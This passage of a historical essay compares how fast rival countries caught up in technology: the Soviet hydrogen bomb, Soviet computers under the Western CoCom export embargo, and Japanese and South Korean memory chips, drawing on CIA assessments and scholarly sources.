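German Goncharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, argued in *The Race Accelerates* that the 1953 bomb "more than closed" the three-year lag, and that by 1955 the Soviet Union was level with the United States and in some respects ahead. He cited the air drops and the accuracy with which Soviet scientists had predicted their bombs' power, while American predictions for some 1954 tests were off by a factor of two or more. These measure the quality of designs. York points out that going from a prototype to a large number of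 weapons typically takes several years, and that American production capacity was larger, which mattered more than a few months' difference in test dates.

### How the Soviet designers got there

Before 1951, American researchers pursued a hydrogen bomb design that did not work. Edward Teller, its main advocate, wanted a fission bomb to start a fusion reaction that would spread through a large quantity of fuel. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and colleagues calculated that the reaction would be extremely hard to start and would probably die out. Ulam and Teller devised the two-stage scheme in early 1951.

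In May 1952 Bethe wrote that any Soviet programme built on information from the spy Klaus Fuchs, who had left Los Alamos in 1946, would have failed as the American one had. He added that the successful design had come from a series of accidents, and that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviets had followed a similar course. Teller replied that the new idea was a fairly small step from what Fuchs had known. Soviet designers found the same idea in March and April 1954, less than two years after Bethe's memorandum.

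Wellerstein and Geist think Soviet scientists found the two-stage design on their own. A Soviet memorandum of January 1954 proposed using a fission bomb to set off something like the Soviet bomb of 1953, which suggests that the second stage grew out of the designers' own earlier work. Even with a two-stage design, Soviet scientists were unsure whether American bombs worked the same way. Wellerstein and Geist also argue that if spies had supplied the design, the Soviet security services would have been glad to claim the credit, since that would have discredited Andrei Sakharov, the bomb's chief designer, who later became a dissident.

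The case for early espionage is stronger than Bethe knew. De Geer's *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2018) reports that Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, told a conference in 1996 that he had collected documents from Fuchs in London on 13 March 1948. They included an idea that later proved central to the two-stage bomb. Fuchs had denied passing the idea on. But Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* points out that the Soviet scientists who saw it in the late 1940s did not understand its importance, and that Teller and Ulam did not either until 1951.

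It is uncertain whether anyone remembered it in 1954. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Sakharov probably never saw Fuchs's report, while his colleague Yakov Zeldovich had studied it and missed the point. The essay suggests that Sakharov may have worked out the idea himself and that Zeldovich then recognised it. Another member of the team, Lev Feoktistov, thought the idea had come too suddenly to be purely Soviet, and that a few words from a spy would have been enough. Thomas Reed, an American weapons designer, argued that there was such a spy, but no document supports him.

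Fuchs's material may also have slowed the Soviets down. Until the end of 1953, they pursued their own version of Teller's failed design, which they had learned about through intelligence. American calculations had discredited that design three years earlier. The Soviets arrived at the two-stage idea within months of giving it up.

The third explanation is fallout. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, argued that a competent laboratory could have learned how the bomb worked from debris of the 1952 test. Bethe agreed, and thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to analyze the debris and build a bomb. He also said that British scientists told him in 1960 that they got the idea from debris the United States had given them from the 1955 Soviet test.

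A Soviet laboratory report counts against this theory for the 1952 test. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955) describes their work of March to June 1954 as the first comprehensive Soviet study of radioactive dust collected from the atmosphere. Soviet scientists had collected very little debris from the 1952 test, and only in March 1953. Holloway also concludes from Goncharov's research that the Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from that test.

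The American tests of 1954 are harder to rule out as a source for the Soviet breakthrough. Soviet aircraft, some flying from China, collected debris that spring in the same weeks as the breakthrough. At a Harvard panel, the historian Mark Kramer suggested that the Soviets had combined their own work with clues from Bravo, according to Harvard Gazette's *How'd the Russians get the H-bomb?* (2009). But the timing is tight, because the aircraft detected nothing unusual before 20 March and the samples were often about 20 days old before anyone analysed them. At the same panel, Holloway called the explanation of independent work "persuasive" and a contribution from Fuchs possible, but said the theories of 1952 fallout and a later spy were unsupported.

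The news of Bravo probably helped the Soviet designers more than its debris did. Goncharov wrote that the explosion convinced them that an effective method existed. Their own calculations had ruled out the other approaches, so it had to be a two-stage scheme. The Franck committee had described this advantage of knowing that a thing can be done in 1945. York guessed that without the American tests the first Soviet two-stage bomb would have come in 1957 or 1958. He may have overestimated the delay, because Soviet scientists had begun looking for a two-stage design in 1952, before the first American test.

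### Why the second lead was shorter

The American lead in atomic bombs lasted four years and six weeks, and the lead in two-stage bombs three years and three weeks. The second lead was shorter because the Soviets started within a month of the Americans, instead of three years after them. The Soviet work itself took longer the second time, with five years and nine months from the 1950 resolution to a two-stage bomb, compared with four years from Stalin's 1945 decree to an atomic bomb.

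The Soviets could start so early because they already had fission bombs, and a hydrogen bomb needs one to set it off. They had largely finished the slow industrial work behind fission bombs by 1950, but this time they lacked the design for the new weapon.

The American lead seems to have come entirely from finding the design first. Teller and Ulam wrote up their idea in March 1951, and the United States tested it just under 20 months later. The Soviet designers had the idea in March and April 1954 and tested it 19 to 21 months later, so both the ideas and the tests were about three years apart. If the Soviets had given up the failed design as early as the Americans did, they might have had almost no lag.

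By 1968 Britain, China and France also had two-stage bombs. Bethe said Britain took about as long after the Soviet test of 1955 as the Soviet Union had taken after the American one, which puts the British bomb in the late 1950s. The table's figures for China and France are upper limits because they are counted to 1968.

| Country | First fission test | Years from then to a two-stage bomb |
|---|---|---|
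| United States | 1945 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 6.2 |
| Britain | 1952 | 5 to 6 |
| France | 1960 | about 8 at most |
| China | 1964 | about 4 at most |

Every country except France developed the hydrogen bomb faster than the one before it. The United States took seven years, but the bomb had low priority for more than four of them, so that figure is a poor guide to how long the work takes. In October 1949 the government's scientific advisers, who opposed building the bomb, gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years, and it took three. Later countries also had the advantage of knowing that the bomb was possible.

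France had that knowledge too, and a fission bomb four years before China, yet Bethe said it took "much longer than the Chinese" to build a hydrogen bomb. He noted that the French collected fallout on the ground, which gave poorer samples than collecting it from the air, and that the United States gave them no debris. But the United States gave China none either, and Bethe called the speed of the Chinese "a puzzle to which I have no solution", so poor samples cannot be the whole explanation.

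The difference between France and China is easier to understand if the missing piece was an idea. Engineers can estimate how long a reactor will take to build, but not how long an idea will take to find. Soviet designers were stuck for years, then found theirs within a few weeks. A rival that already has the first generation of a technology has less work left, but it may not find the remaining step quickly.

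## Soviet computers and the Western embargo, 1948 to 1991

Soviet engineers began work on their country's first electronic computer, the MESM, in 1948, and it ran in 1951. Like modern computers, it kept its program in memory, and it came only two years after the first computer of that type, Britain's EDSAC. According to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979), no other country in continental Europe had one yet, and in 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to produce computers in series.

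Soviet engineers matched the first computers in half the time they took to match the atomic bomb, but they never matched later ones. The CIA's secret 1985 assessment, *Soviet Computer Technology: Little Prospect for Catching Up*, put the Soviet Union behind the United States in every field of general-purpose computing. The gap ranged from about three years in memory chips to more than ten in fast disk storage.

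The United States and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee that coordinated their export controls from 1949 to 1994. Scholars disagree about how much of the Soviet lag in computing was due to this embargo and how much was due to the Soviet economy itself.

| Product | Western original | Soviet equivalent | First-copy time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer with its program in memory | EDSAC, 1949 | MESM, 1951 | 2 years |
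| Family of compatible mainframes | IBM System/360, 1965 | Ryad-1, 1972 | 7 years |
| 8-bit microprocessor | Intel 8080A, 1973 | K580, 1978 | 5 years |
| 16-bit microprocessor | Intel 8086, 1977 | K1810, 1983 | 6 years |
| Supercomputer | Cray-1, 1976 | none by late 1984 | over 8 years |

The dates for the microprocessors are the CIA's.

### Falling behind with original designs

The Soviet Union first fell behind while its engineers were still designing their own machines. In the early 1950s both superpowers used computers for scientific and engineering calculations. Soviet engineers often preferred analogue computers, which represent quantities as voltages or currents and were simpler to build. Digital computers turned out to be far better at keeping records, which became their largest use in the West. American firms that already sold cash registers, typewriters and punchcard machines to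 offices knew how to find customers for computers. The Soviet Union had no such firms, and its planners saw little need for computers in offices.

Between 1960 and 1963, IBM built over 14,000 machines in its 1400 series. The Soviet Union built perhaps 3,000 machines of its main model of the period, the M-20, including the transistor version, over about 15 years. The transistor version appeared in late 1964, six years after the first large commercial transistor computer in the United States.

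Goodman attributes this delay mainly to Soviet priorities. He argues that the military could have had better computers sooner if it had pressed for them, and that it must have decided not to, since it knew what the Americans were doing. No shock comparable to Hiroshima made computers a top priority.

Soviet leaders changed their minds gradually during the 1960s, as economic growth slowed and the military saw that its small computer industry could not keep up. Offices and factories needed a compatible family, a range of small and large computers that all run the same programs, so a growing enterprise can move to a bigger machine without rewriting its software. In 1964 IBM announced such a family, the System/360, and by 1970 it had built more than 35,000 of them. The Soviet counterpart, the Ural-10 series of 1965, was hard to program and badly suited to record-keeping. Goodman doubts that factories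 made more than 1,000 of them.

### The decision to copy IBM

The Soviet government then chose to copy the System/360, though accounts differ about when. According to Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, a journal of the American think tank RAND, a high official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences leaked the decision in about 1964. The official history dates it to December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed an agreement with five East European allies. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, the Moscow institute that led the project cited IBM's success in a 1966 report. Levin, in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, dates the practical work to late 1967 and 1968. The first copies went into production in 1972, so copying took under three years by the official date, about eight by the leak, and four to five by Levin's account.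 Levin's account is probably the fairest measure of how long the work took.

A Soviet official said in 1973 that the project, called the Unified System or Ryad ("series"), involved 70 to 80 research and production enterprises and several hundred thousand workers, engineers and scientists, a workforce comparable in size to the atomic project's. A lack of effort can therefore no longer explain the gap after 1969.

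Copying IBM's computers was supposed to save time, because IBM had already found out which design would sell, and a compatible machine could run the billions of dollars' worth of software that IBM's customers had written. Yet the CIA's *Soviet Ryad Computer Program*, written when large-scale production was still years away, judged the project to be in serious trouble and at least three years late. The Minsk factory made a small batch of the first model, the ES-1020, and took it back for redesign within two months. When Moscow displayed six of the seven planned models in May 1973, only three were in production, one of them a Hungarian machine based on a French design.

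The engineers copied the architecture of IBM's machines (the instructions and data formats that programs rely on), but not the electronics. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), which Goodman co-wrote, called Ryad "effectively a reverse engineering" of the System/360. A year later he preferred "functional duplication", because nobody had ever copied a major computer down to its components.

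The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) reports that Soviet factories tried to reproduce integrated circuits made by the American firm Texas Instruments, ran into production problems and had to add a transistor to the design. Because the Soviet circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's, Soviet engineers could make almost no use of IBM's lowest-level control code and had to write their own.

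The large ES-1050 suffered most. Its circuits ran extremely hot, and its designers mounted them on 12-layer circuit boards, a type that Western engineering journals had praised. American engineers had since lost enthusiasm for such boards because more of them came out defective with each added layer, and they typically used no more than four layers. The CIA's analysts thought that the Soviet designers might not have noticed this change. The designers had read what Western companies published about the method but lacked the tacit knowledge of how it failed. Some ES-1050s reportedly stood idle, or nearly so, for long periods after installation.

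### A moving target

IBM brought out the System/370, the successor to its System/360, before the first Soviet copies of the System/360 appeared. Soviet and East European engineers copied the System/370 too, and delivered their version, Ryad-2, from 1977. The CIA found that both generations of copies reached their first Soviet customers seven to eight years after the IBM originals.

The historian Chris Miller argues that copying kept the Soviet Union behind, because by the time its engineers had fully reproduced a Western product or plant, the technology had moved on. Copying can begin only once the original exists, and a cautious copier also waits to see what sells. IBM announced the System/360 in 1964, Soviet engineers began practical work on a copy in 1967, and factories started production in 1972. If every round involves three years of waiting and five of copying, the copier finishes each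 one eight years behind. It can catch up only by copying faster, starting before the product is released, or moving to a design of its own.

This argument alone implies a constant time gap, and the gap was constant for the two Ryad generations. But by 1991 successive computer products could be less than two years apart, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), so an imitator five years behind would be more than two products behind.

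The argument does not explain why the Soviet Union was behind to begin with. The Ural machines, which were Soviet designs, were already comparable only to IBM's models of five years earlier. Copying also does not always fail. The American firm RCA copied the System/360 architecture before the Soviets did, and Goodman considered Japanese companies the most successful copiers.

### Copying a microprocessor

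Intel sold the first microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip, in 1971. It was called the 4004, and the earliest Soviet microprocessors that the CIA identified date from 1976. The best-known Soviet copy, the K580, was a close but not exact version of Intel's 8080A and appeared five years after it. Intel's 8086, an ancestor of the processors in most personal computers, took Soviet engineers six years to copy. For nine chips that the CIA could match with an American original, the first Soviet copy appeared three to seven years after the original, or about five years on average.

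As with the mainframes, Soviet engineers had to adapt the American designs to what their factories could make. They relied heavily on "bit-slice" designs, which split the processor among several simpler chips. Western firms did not do this with the most common type of chip because it was inefficient. The CIA took the Soviet use of bit-slice designs as a sign that the factories could not reliably make a complete processor on one chip.

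The gap in quantity was far larger. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected from fragmentary information that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times lower, or about 60,000 to 600,000 chips. American manufacturers credited much of their high yield, the share of chips that work, to long production runs, which helped them quickly find the steps that were ruining chips. A factory that makes few chips finds these faults more slowly, and the resulting low yield keeps its output low.

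By the 1980s, copying Western designs had become official practice. CPU Shack's *The Story of the Soviet 8080 Processor* (2021) reports that Soviet engineers also designed some chips with no Western equivalent, but sometimes described them as copies because they had been instructed to copy the West.

### What CoCom blocked and what got through

CoCom was a "gentlemen's agreement" among the United States, most of the other NATO countries and Japan, and it never became a treaty. Members met in Paris to agree on lists of military and "dual-use" (both civilian and military) goods that they promised not to sell to the Soviet bloc. The lists included computers, software, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article on what CoCom's history implies for controls on China, concludes that the system worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the lists were short,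 and leaked badly after that.

Some of the leaks were legal, because a member could ask for an exception if it showed that an item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. In the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved, there were thousands of exceptions a year. One allowed an American company, Bryant Grinder, to sell machines for making precision ball bearings. These machines probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

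*Selling the Russians the Rope?* summarises critics who argued that the controls also concentrated too much on products and too little on skills and know-how. A Pentagon study of 1976, the Bucy Report, had made the same point. A computer the Soviet Union bought would be out of date in a few years, whereas the knowledge of how to make one could be used to produce many more. The CIA agreed in 1985 that complete factories or detailed production know-how could narrow a gap, "at least temporarily".

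Other technology reached the Soviet Union through spying. In 1963 the KGB set up a branch called Directorate T to obtain Western technology, including better integrated circuits. By the early 1980s it had about 1,000 officers abroad, including some 60 at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley and 100 at the embassy in Tokyo. They placed agents in Western firms, bribed customs officials and set up front companies to buy what CoCom members would not sell to Moscow. In 1982 CIA deputy director John McMahon said that about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had was acquired through intelligence services. Much of what Western governments know about Directorate T comes from the Farewell documents, which an engineer who had worked there passed to the West.

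Western companies also helped willingly. Firms based in the United States and West Germany helped build the Soviet Union's most advanced chip factory. In the most notorious case, Japan's Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg violated CoCom's rules by selling computer-controlled milling machines to Soviet buyers. A Leningrad shipyard used them to cut submarine propellers so quiet that NATO could no longer track the submarines. American analysts discovered this in 1987. Toshiba had refused to sell to the Soviets until it learned that French firms were selling them similar machines.

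Leaks helped most in cases like the milling machines, where much of the skill was built into the machine, the shipyard needed only a limited number of propellers, and Soviet industry could not ignore the navy as a customer. A computer industry, by contrast, needs thousands of parts of reliable quality, year after year, and customers who know how to use the product.

The CIA concluded in 1980 that IBM's technical documents, some of them openly available, had helped Soviet engineers develop the Ryad computers more than the IBM machines they obtained did. The Soviet Union legally owned some IBM systems and could take part in SHARE, the main group through which IBM's customers exchanged programs.

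### How wide the gap was, and who measured it

The CIA's 1985 assessment contains the most detailed set of estimates. It compared the dates when equivalent American and Soviet civilian products first reached customers.

| Type of product | American lead, 1984 |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 years |
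| Magnetic disks | about 10 years |

Allowing for quantity, quality and cost would add about four years to the Soviet lag in mainframes and "several" in most other categories. In 1979 the Soviet Union hoped to make 1,000 minicomputers a year in its main series by 1982. The American company DEC, whose PDP-11 was the model for two of the Soviet designs, had almost 100,000 PDP-11s installed by the end of 1981.

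Other estimates fall within the same range, partly because they are so broad. *Time* reported that Western experts thought Soviet computers were three to ten years behind and not catching up. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* put the lag at five to ten years or more, and in 1988 a National Research Council committee chaired by Goodman put it at about five to ten years for many computer technologies. The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* estimated a lag of about five years in Soviet military technology in general and as much as 15 in some areas of computing.

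Forecasts of the gap were less reliable. In 1980 the CIA expected that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using computers comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s, a gap of about 15 years. By 1985 its analysts suspected that the newest Ryad models, then entering production, were copies of machines IBM had introduced in the late 1970s. Both judgements could be right, because a model enters production before it comes into general use, but the later one does not suggest that the gap was growing rapidly.

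Estimating how much of the gap came from the embargo is harder still, because it means guessing what the Soviet Union would have done without one. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated from the Farewell documents that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s.

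The two Pentagon estimates are hard to reconcile if both describe the whole lead. Mountain's puts it at two to five years in 1978, while the later one implies close to ten. They fit together only if Mountain meant the part of the lead that the controls had caused. The later estimate also implies that the Soviet Union covered 16 years of technical development in ten, since it puts the country 11 years behind in 1975 and 5 years behind in 1985.

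The CIA's dates do not support such a large change. In 1977 the Soviet Union had an equivalent of an Intel chip from 1974, and in 1978 it had the K580, five years after the 8080A. Measured by first deliveries, the microprocessor gap was therefore around three to five years in the late 1970s and four to six in 1984. The Pentagon may have counted quantity and quality as well, which would explain its high starting figure. But its final figure matches the CIA's gap in first deliveries, so if it switched measures, the switch would account for some of the narrowing.

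The officials who produced these numbers also had a stake in them. According to Multinational Monitor (1987), the Defense Department often led the push for strict controls, while American business interests often led the push for lenient ones. A finding that controls had a large effect justified Mountain's office, and a finding that theft was shrinking the American lead supported tighter controls. Exporters benefited from the conclusion that controls were futile. The CIA was not neutral either. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) describes the agency warning that year that Soviet acquisition of American technology had become a significant threat to national security. Yet in 1985 the CIA's specialists expected the American lead to grow slightly. A National Academies panel that reviewed the intelligence confirmed the reports of Soviet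 acquisition but found it too early to judge the effects of recent changes in the controls.

### Embargo or economy

The economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet acquisition of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities, because it helped to delay them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* puts most of the blame on the Soviet economy. The Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it sought, but its economy could not absorb it or spread it from one factory to another. The paper describes Chinese firms as much better at both.

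Hanson gave some of the best evidence for the opposing view. Soviet managers who bought British chemical equipment made the exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve to specify using both hands and making three counterclockwise turns. The managers' bonuses depended on meeting production quotas, so trying something new was risky and brought little reward.

The two explanations are easiest to separate in cases where the embargo did not apply. If the embargo was what held Soviet industry back, Soviet engineers should have done well with technology they could get freely. IBM's software was freely available to them, but Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to adapt IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. The CIA attributed this partly to differences in hardware, inexperience with large programs and the low morale of young programmers assigned to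 tedious translation.

A Japanese company sold the Soviet Union a complete factory for plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that withstands radiation. It handed over the plant, in Yerevan, in December 1976, with documents detailed enough to build duplicates, and stopped making plated-wire memory itself the same year. The Yerevan plant could make 120 million bits a year, more than the company's plants in Japan. In its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 percent of capacity. The CIA's source blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the equipment. One factory's first year and a half is weak evidence, but it is hard to see how a looser embargo would have helped the plant.

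Customers had similar trouble using the computers they received. A research institute in Uzbekistan ran its ES-1020 for three years in a room without air conditioning, where the machine overheated and worked three hours a day instead of the planned 15. Replacing a faulty part could take a year. Factory managers' targets were based on the number of processors made, so they gave little thought to repairs. Goodman judged that by 1979 the Soviet Union was producing more computers than it could support. Another CIA assessment found the worst problems in mass production and mass use, not in design. The 1985 assessment listed causes of the Soviet lag including central planning, secrecy, weak incentives and poor customer support, but not Western export controls.

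Other evidence favours Hanson, though not conclusively. Soviet agents illegally acquired hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment for designing and making chips, according to a CIA official, and the Soviet lag was shortest in chips. The shorter lag could mean that the lack of embargoed equipment had been holding Soviet factories back, but it could also mean that the government gave chips priority because the military needed them.

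East Germany, like the Soviet Union, had a planned economy and faced the embargo, but it had closer contact with the West. Its ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, while Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on the Soviet ES-1020. The CIA thought the workmanship of the ES-1040's circuit boards was close to Western standards and attributed part of the East Germans' success to access to technology in West Germany. Contact with Western engineers seems to have mattered even within a planned economy. But CoCom was only partly responsible for the lack of contact elsewhere. Goodman points out that Moscow's own limits on foreign travel kept Soviet specialists from learning what they legally could, and that secrecy at home stopped them from sharing what they had learned.

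Western Europe had no central planning and faced no embargo, yet its computer makers still struggled to compete with American ones, even at home. Some Soviet lag was therefore likely under any policy. But a French or West German business could buy an IBM computer with IBM's service, while a Soviet enterprise usually had to wait for a Ryad. On this evidence, the embargo probably did more to keep good computers away from Soviet users than to stop Soviet factories from learning to make them.

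A better test would compare the output of identical Western machines in Soviet and Western factories, or track the Soviet lag in controlled and uncontrolled products before and after CoCom tightened its lists in the 1980s. If the lag grew only for the controlled products, Hanson would have the stronger case. The available estimates are too coarse to show this. CoCom and the Soviet planned economy were both gone by 1994, but Russia was still making variants of old Western processors in 2021, according to CPU Shack.

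## Japan and South Korea in memory chips, 1970 to 1993

In 1970 the American company Intel introduced the first successful DRAM, a memory chip that held 1,024 bits. American firms dominated DRAM for most of the decade, then lost the lead to Japanese firms. South Korea's Samsung was about four years behind in 1983, but in 1992 it passed the Japanese firms to become the largest seller of DRAM. The Soviet Union was similarly far behind in memory chips and never caught up.

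Chipmakers name each generation of DRAM after the number of bits on a chip, which quadruples from one generation to the next. The 1K chip held about a thousand bits. The 4K, 16K, 64K, 256K, 1M (about a million bits), 4M, 16M and 64M chips followed. A new generation arrives every three to four years, according to Shin (2015), *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*. A firm four years behind therefore releases its chip when the leaders are already moving to the next one.

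Shin notes that the lead in memory changed hands twice, while Intel kept the lead in microprocessors, which it had created. Memory chips need very expensive factories but less design work than other main types of chip, which suits a newcomer with money and manufacturing skill. Shin measures leadership by market share because it is often hard to tell who is ahead technically. In flash memory, for example, a later type that keeps its contents without power, Toshiba was often first to develop a new generation and Samsung first to sell it in volume.

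### Japan's pursuit of a moving target

Japanese firms started from American technology. In the 1960s and 1970s major American chipmakers could not invest directly in Japan, so they sold licences to Japanese companies (Irwin and Klenow, 1994, *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*). Japan also charged a 15 percent tariff on imported integrated circuits for many years. It cut the rate to 12 percent in 1972 and to about 10 percent, the American rate, by 1980, when its firms needed less protection. By 1976 Japanese firms dominated their home market in all but the most advanced chips. Borrus, Tyson and Zysman (1984), in *Creating Advantage*, drew on policies of this kind to argue that governments can create a competitive advantage in particular industries.

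Licences and a protected market did not bring Japan to the technological frontier. American firms introduced the 4K chip as Japanese firms were closing the gap in the 1K, and they had the 16K by the time the Japanese had nearly succeeded with the 4K. Soviet engineers copying IBM had the same problem.

In the second half of the 1970s, Japanese firms began working on two generations of chips at once: the 16K chip, which the Americans already had, and the 64K chip, which both countries were still developing. They finished a 64K chip in 1979, at nearly the same time as the Americans. Japan had caught up nine years after Intel's first chip.

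Japanese engineers could work ahead on DRAM because its development was much easier to predict than that of IBM's computers. Everyone in the industry knew that the next chip would hold four times as many bits in smaller circuits.

### What the government project contributed

The Japanese state paid for part of this work. In 1975 the public telephone company, NTT, started a project on very large-scale integration (VLSI), meaning chips far denser than those of the time. A VLSI research association followed in 1976. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, Japanese DRAM development accelerated with these two projects.

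The association's members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, and it ran a joint laboratory for four years. *半導体の歴史* ("History of semiconductors") describes how the members divided the work. The joint laboratory aimed at the basic technology for a 1M chip, three generations beyond the 16K. Two other laboratories worked on practical methods for making 64K and 256K chips. Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi shared one, which focused on fitting more onto a chip, and NEC and Toshiba shared the other, which focused on performance.

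Researchers disagree about how much the VLSI project mattered. Reports by the US House of Representatives in the early 1980s tended to stress its importance. Shin notes that later researchers found that the firms had really cooperated only on electron-beam equipment, and that the joint laboratories received 15 to 20 percent of the budget. The project produced more than 1,000 patents, most of them for small improvements. Shin still thinks the project helped by pointing the firms towards the next generation and better manufacturing.

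The Japanese history gives more credit to the two laboratories that groups of firms ran for themselves. The laboratories continued without subsidies until 1986, and the exchange of know-how brought the weaker firms closer to the level of the stronger ones. NTT similarly passed its designs and production methods for 64K and 256K chips to other Japanese companies at little cost.

This kind of sharing helps explain why several Japanese firms became strong in DRAM at the same time. It is harder to say how many years it saved, because the firms were also spending heavily on their own research and factories.

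### Better chips and steadier spending

In 1980 the American computer company Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese manufacturers. Chips from the best American firm had six times as many errors as chips from the worst Japanese firm. This was one customer's test of one generation of chips, but Hewlett-Packard had no obvious reason to favour Japanese suppliers. Japanese firms also charged less.

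Japanese firms had focused their research more on manufacturing than on new chip designs, which probably helped raise their yields. Irwin and Klenow cite an estimate that when Japanese and American firms began making 16K chips in 1978, only about 2 percent of the chips worked. By 1982 the share had reached 39 percent for Japanese firms and 26 percent for American firms. At those rates a Japanese wafer produced 50 percent more good chips, so if wafers cost the same, each good chip cost a third less.

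Japanese firms also invested more, and more steadily. Between 1973 and 1978 they spent 17.8 percent of their sales on plant and equipment, compared with 12 percent for American firms, which cut back after the oil shock of 1973. The American companies that sold memory chips were mostly specialists with no other income, because antitrust rules kept IBM and AT&T from selling chips on the open market. Japanese chipmakers were divisions of large electronics companies, which could support them in bad years with profits from other products.

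Japanese firms also gained an advantage by adopting larger wafers earlier than American firms. In the late 1970s the industry was moving from 3-inch to 5-inch wafers, which hold more chips but make it harder to keep quality stable. American firms, as market leaders, were cautious about the change. Japanese firms took the risk and lowered their costs once their yields stabilized.

Accounts differ slightly on when Japan took the lead. Shin dates it to 1980 and attributes it mainly to cheap, reliable 16K chips. The Japanese museum considers Japan behind in the 16K generation and ahead from the 64K generation on. Both could be right, because Shin is counting sales while the museum seems to be comparing technology.

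Published figures for Japan's share are also less consistent than they look:

| What the figure covers | Japanese share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 64K chips, 1981 | over 70% | *The Fab visualizations* |
| 64K chips, 1985 | over 60% | *The Fab visualizations* |
| 256K chips, 1985 | over 90% | *The Fab visualizations* |
| DRAM as a whole, peak | 76% | Ding |
| DRAM as a whole, 1980s | 90% | Semiconductor History Museum of Japan |

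The generation figures come from *The Fab visualizations*, an unsigned online history, and need some caution. The 76 percent comes from Ding (2021), *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, a thesis on how new technologies change the balance between states. The 90 percent comes from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *DRAM capacity increases, the shift to CMOS advances*. It probably describes the newest generation, since Japan had only about 60 percent of the 64K chips still selling in 1985 and so could hardly have had 90 percent of all DRAM. By any of these figures, Japan went from behind to clearly dominant in one or two generations. Most American manufacturers, including Intel, gave up making DRAM.

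### The American reply

American producers accused Japanese firms of dumping, or selling chips abroad at unfairly low prices. In 1986 the American and Japanese governments signed a five-year Semiconductor Trade Agreement, which aimed to stop the dumping and open the Japanese market to foreign chips. In March 1987 the United States announced duties on Japanese products that contained Japanese chips, and Japan promised to cut DRAM production to raise prices.

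The agreement propped up DRAM prices. The price of a 256K chip would normally have kept falling, but it rose slightly over the next three years. Shin cites an estimate that Japanese firms made $3 billion to $4 billion in extra profit. American producers gained time to reorganise, though by then Texas Instruments and Micron were the only serious American producers left. The higher prices also helped new entrants, above all Samsung.

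### Samsung's entry

South Korea's chip industry began in the mid-1960s, when American companies opened plants there to assemble imported parts with cheap labour. A joint venture started the country's first wafer-processing plant in 1974, but ran short of money and soon sold it to Samsung (Kim, 1996, *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry*). Korean electronics firms depended on chips from Japan, but deliveries were unreliable. The firms suspected that their Japanese suppliers, who competed with them in finished products, were holding chips back. These suspicions gave Samsung a reason to make its own chips, much as an export control would have.

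In February 1983 Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, decided to invest massively in memory chips. The Korea Development Institute, a government research body, advised against this kind of project in a confidential report, arguing that a chip industry needed a population of over 100 million, an income per head above $10,000 and a home market that bought more than half the output. In East Asia only Japan met those conditions. A senior official said privately that chips would be Lee's first business failure.

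The institute made much the same mistake as General Groves had about the Soviet bomb. It did not account for one business group putting its best people and most of its spare money into a single product and selling it abroad. South Korea still exported about 90 percent of its chips in 1989.

Samsung's managers chose DRAM because the market was large, the design was relatively simple, and Japanese firms had already shown that a latecomer could succeed. In November 1983 Samsung had a working 64K chip, based on a design licensed from the American firm Micron. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years* reports that Samsung built its factory in six months instead of the usual two to three years, and that its gap with the leaders shrank from ten years to four.

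| Generation | Samsung's chip | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | 1983 | about 4 years |
| 256K | 1984 | 2 to 3 years |
| 1M | 1986 | about 1 year |
| 4M | 1988 or 1989 | 6 months to 1 year |
| 16M | mass production in 1991 | first to mass-produce, slightly late with a sample |
| 64M | 1992 | none; Samsung was first |

If Samsung trailed the leaders by four years with its 64K chip of November 1983 and by six months with its 4M chip of February 1988, it covered nearly eight years of their progress in a little over four. Soviet mainframes, by comparison, had come no closer to IBM's.

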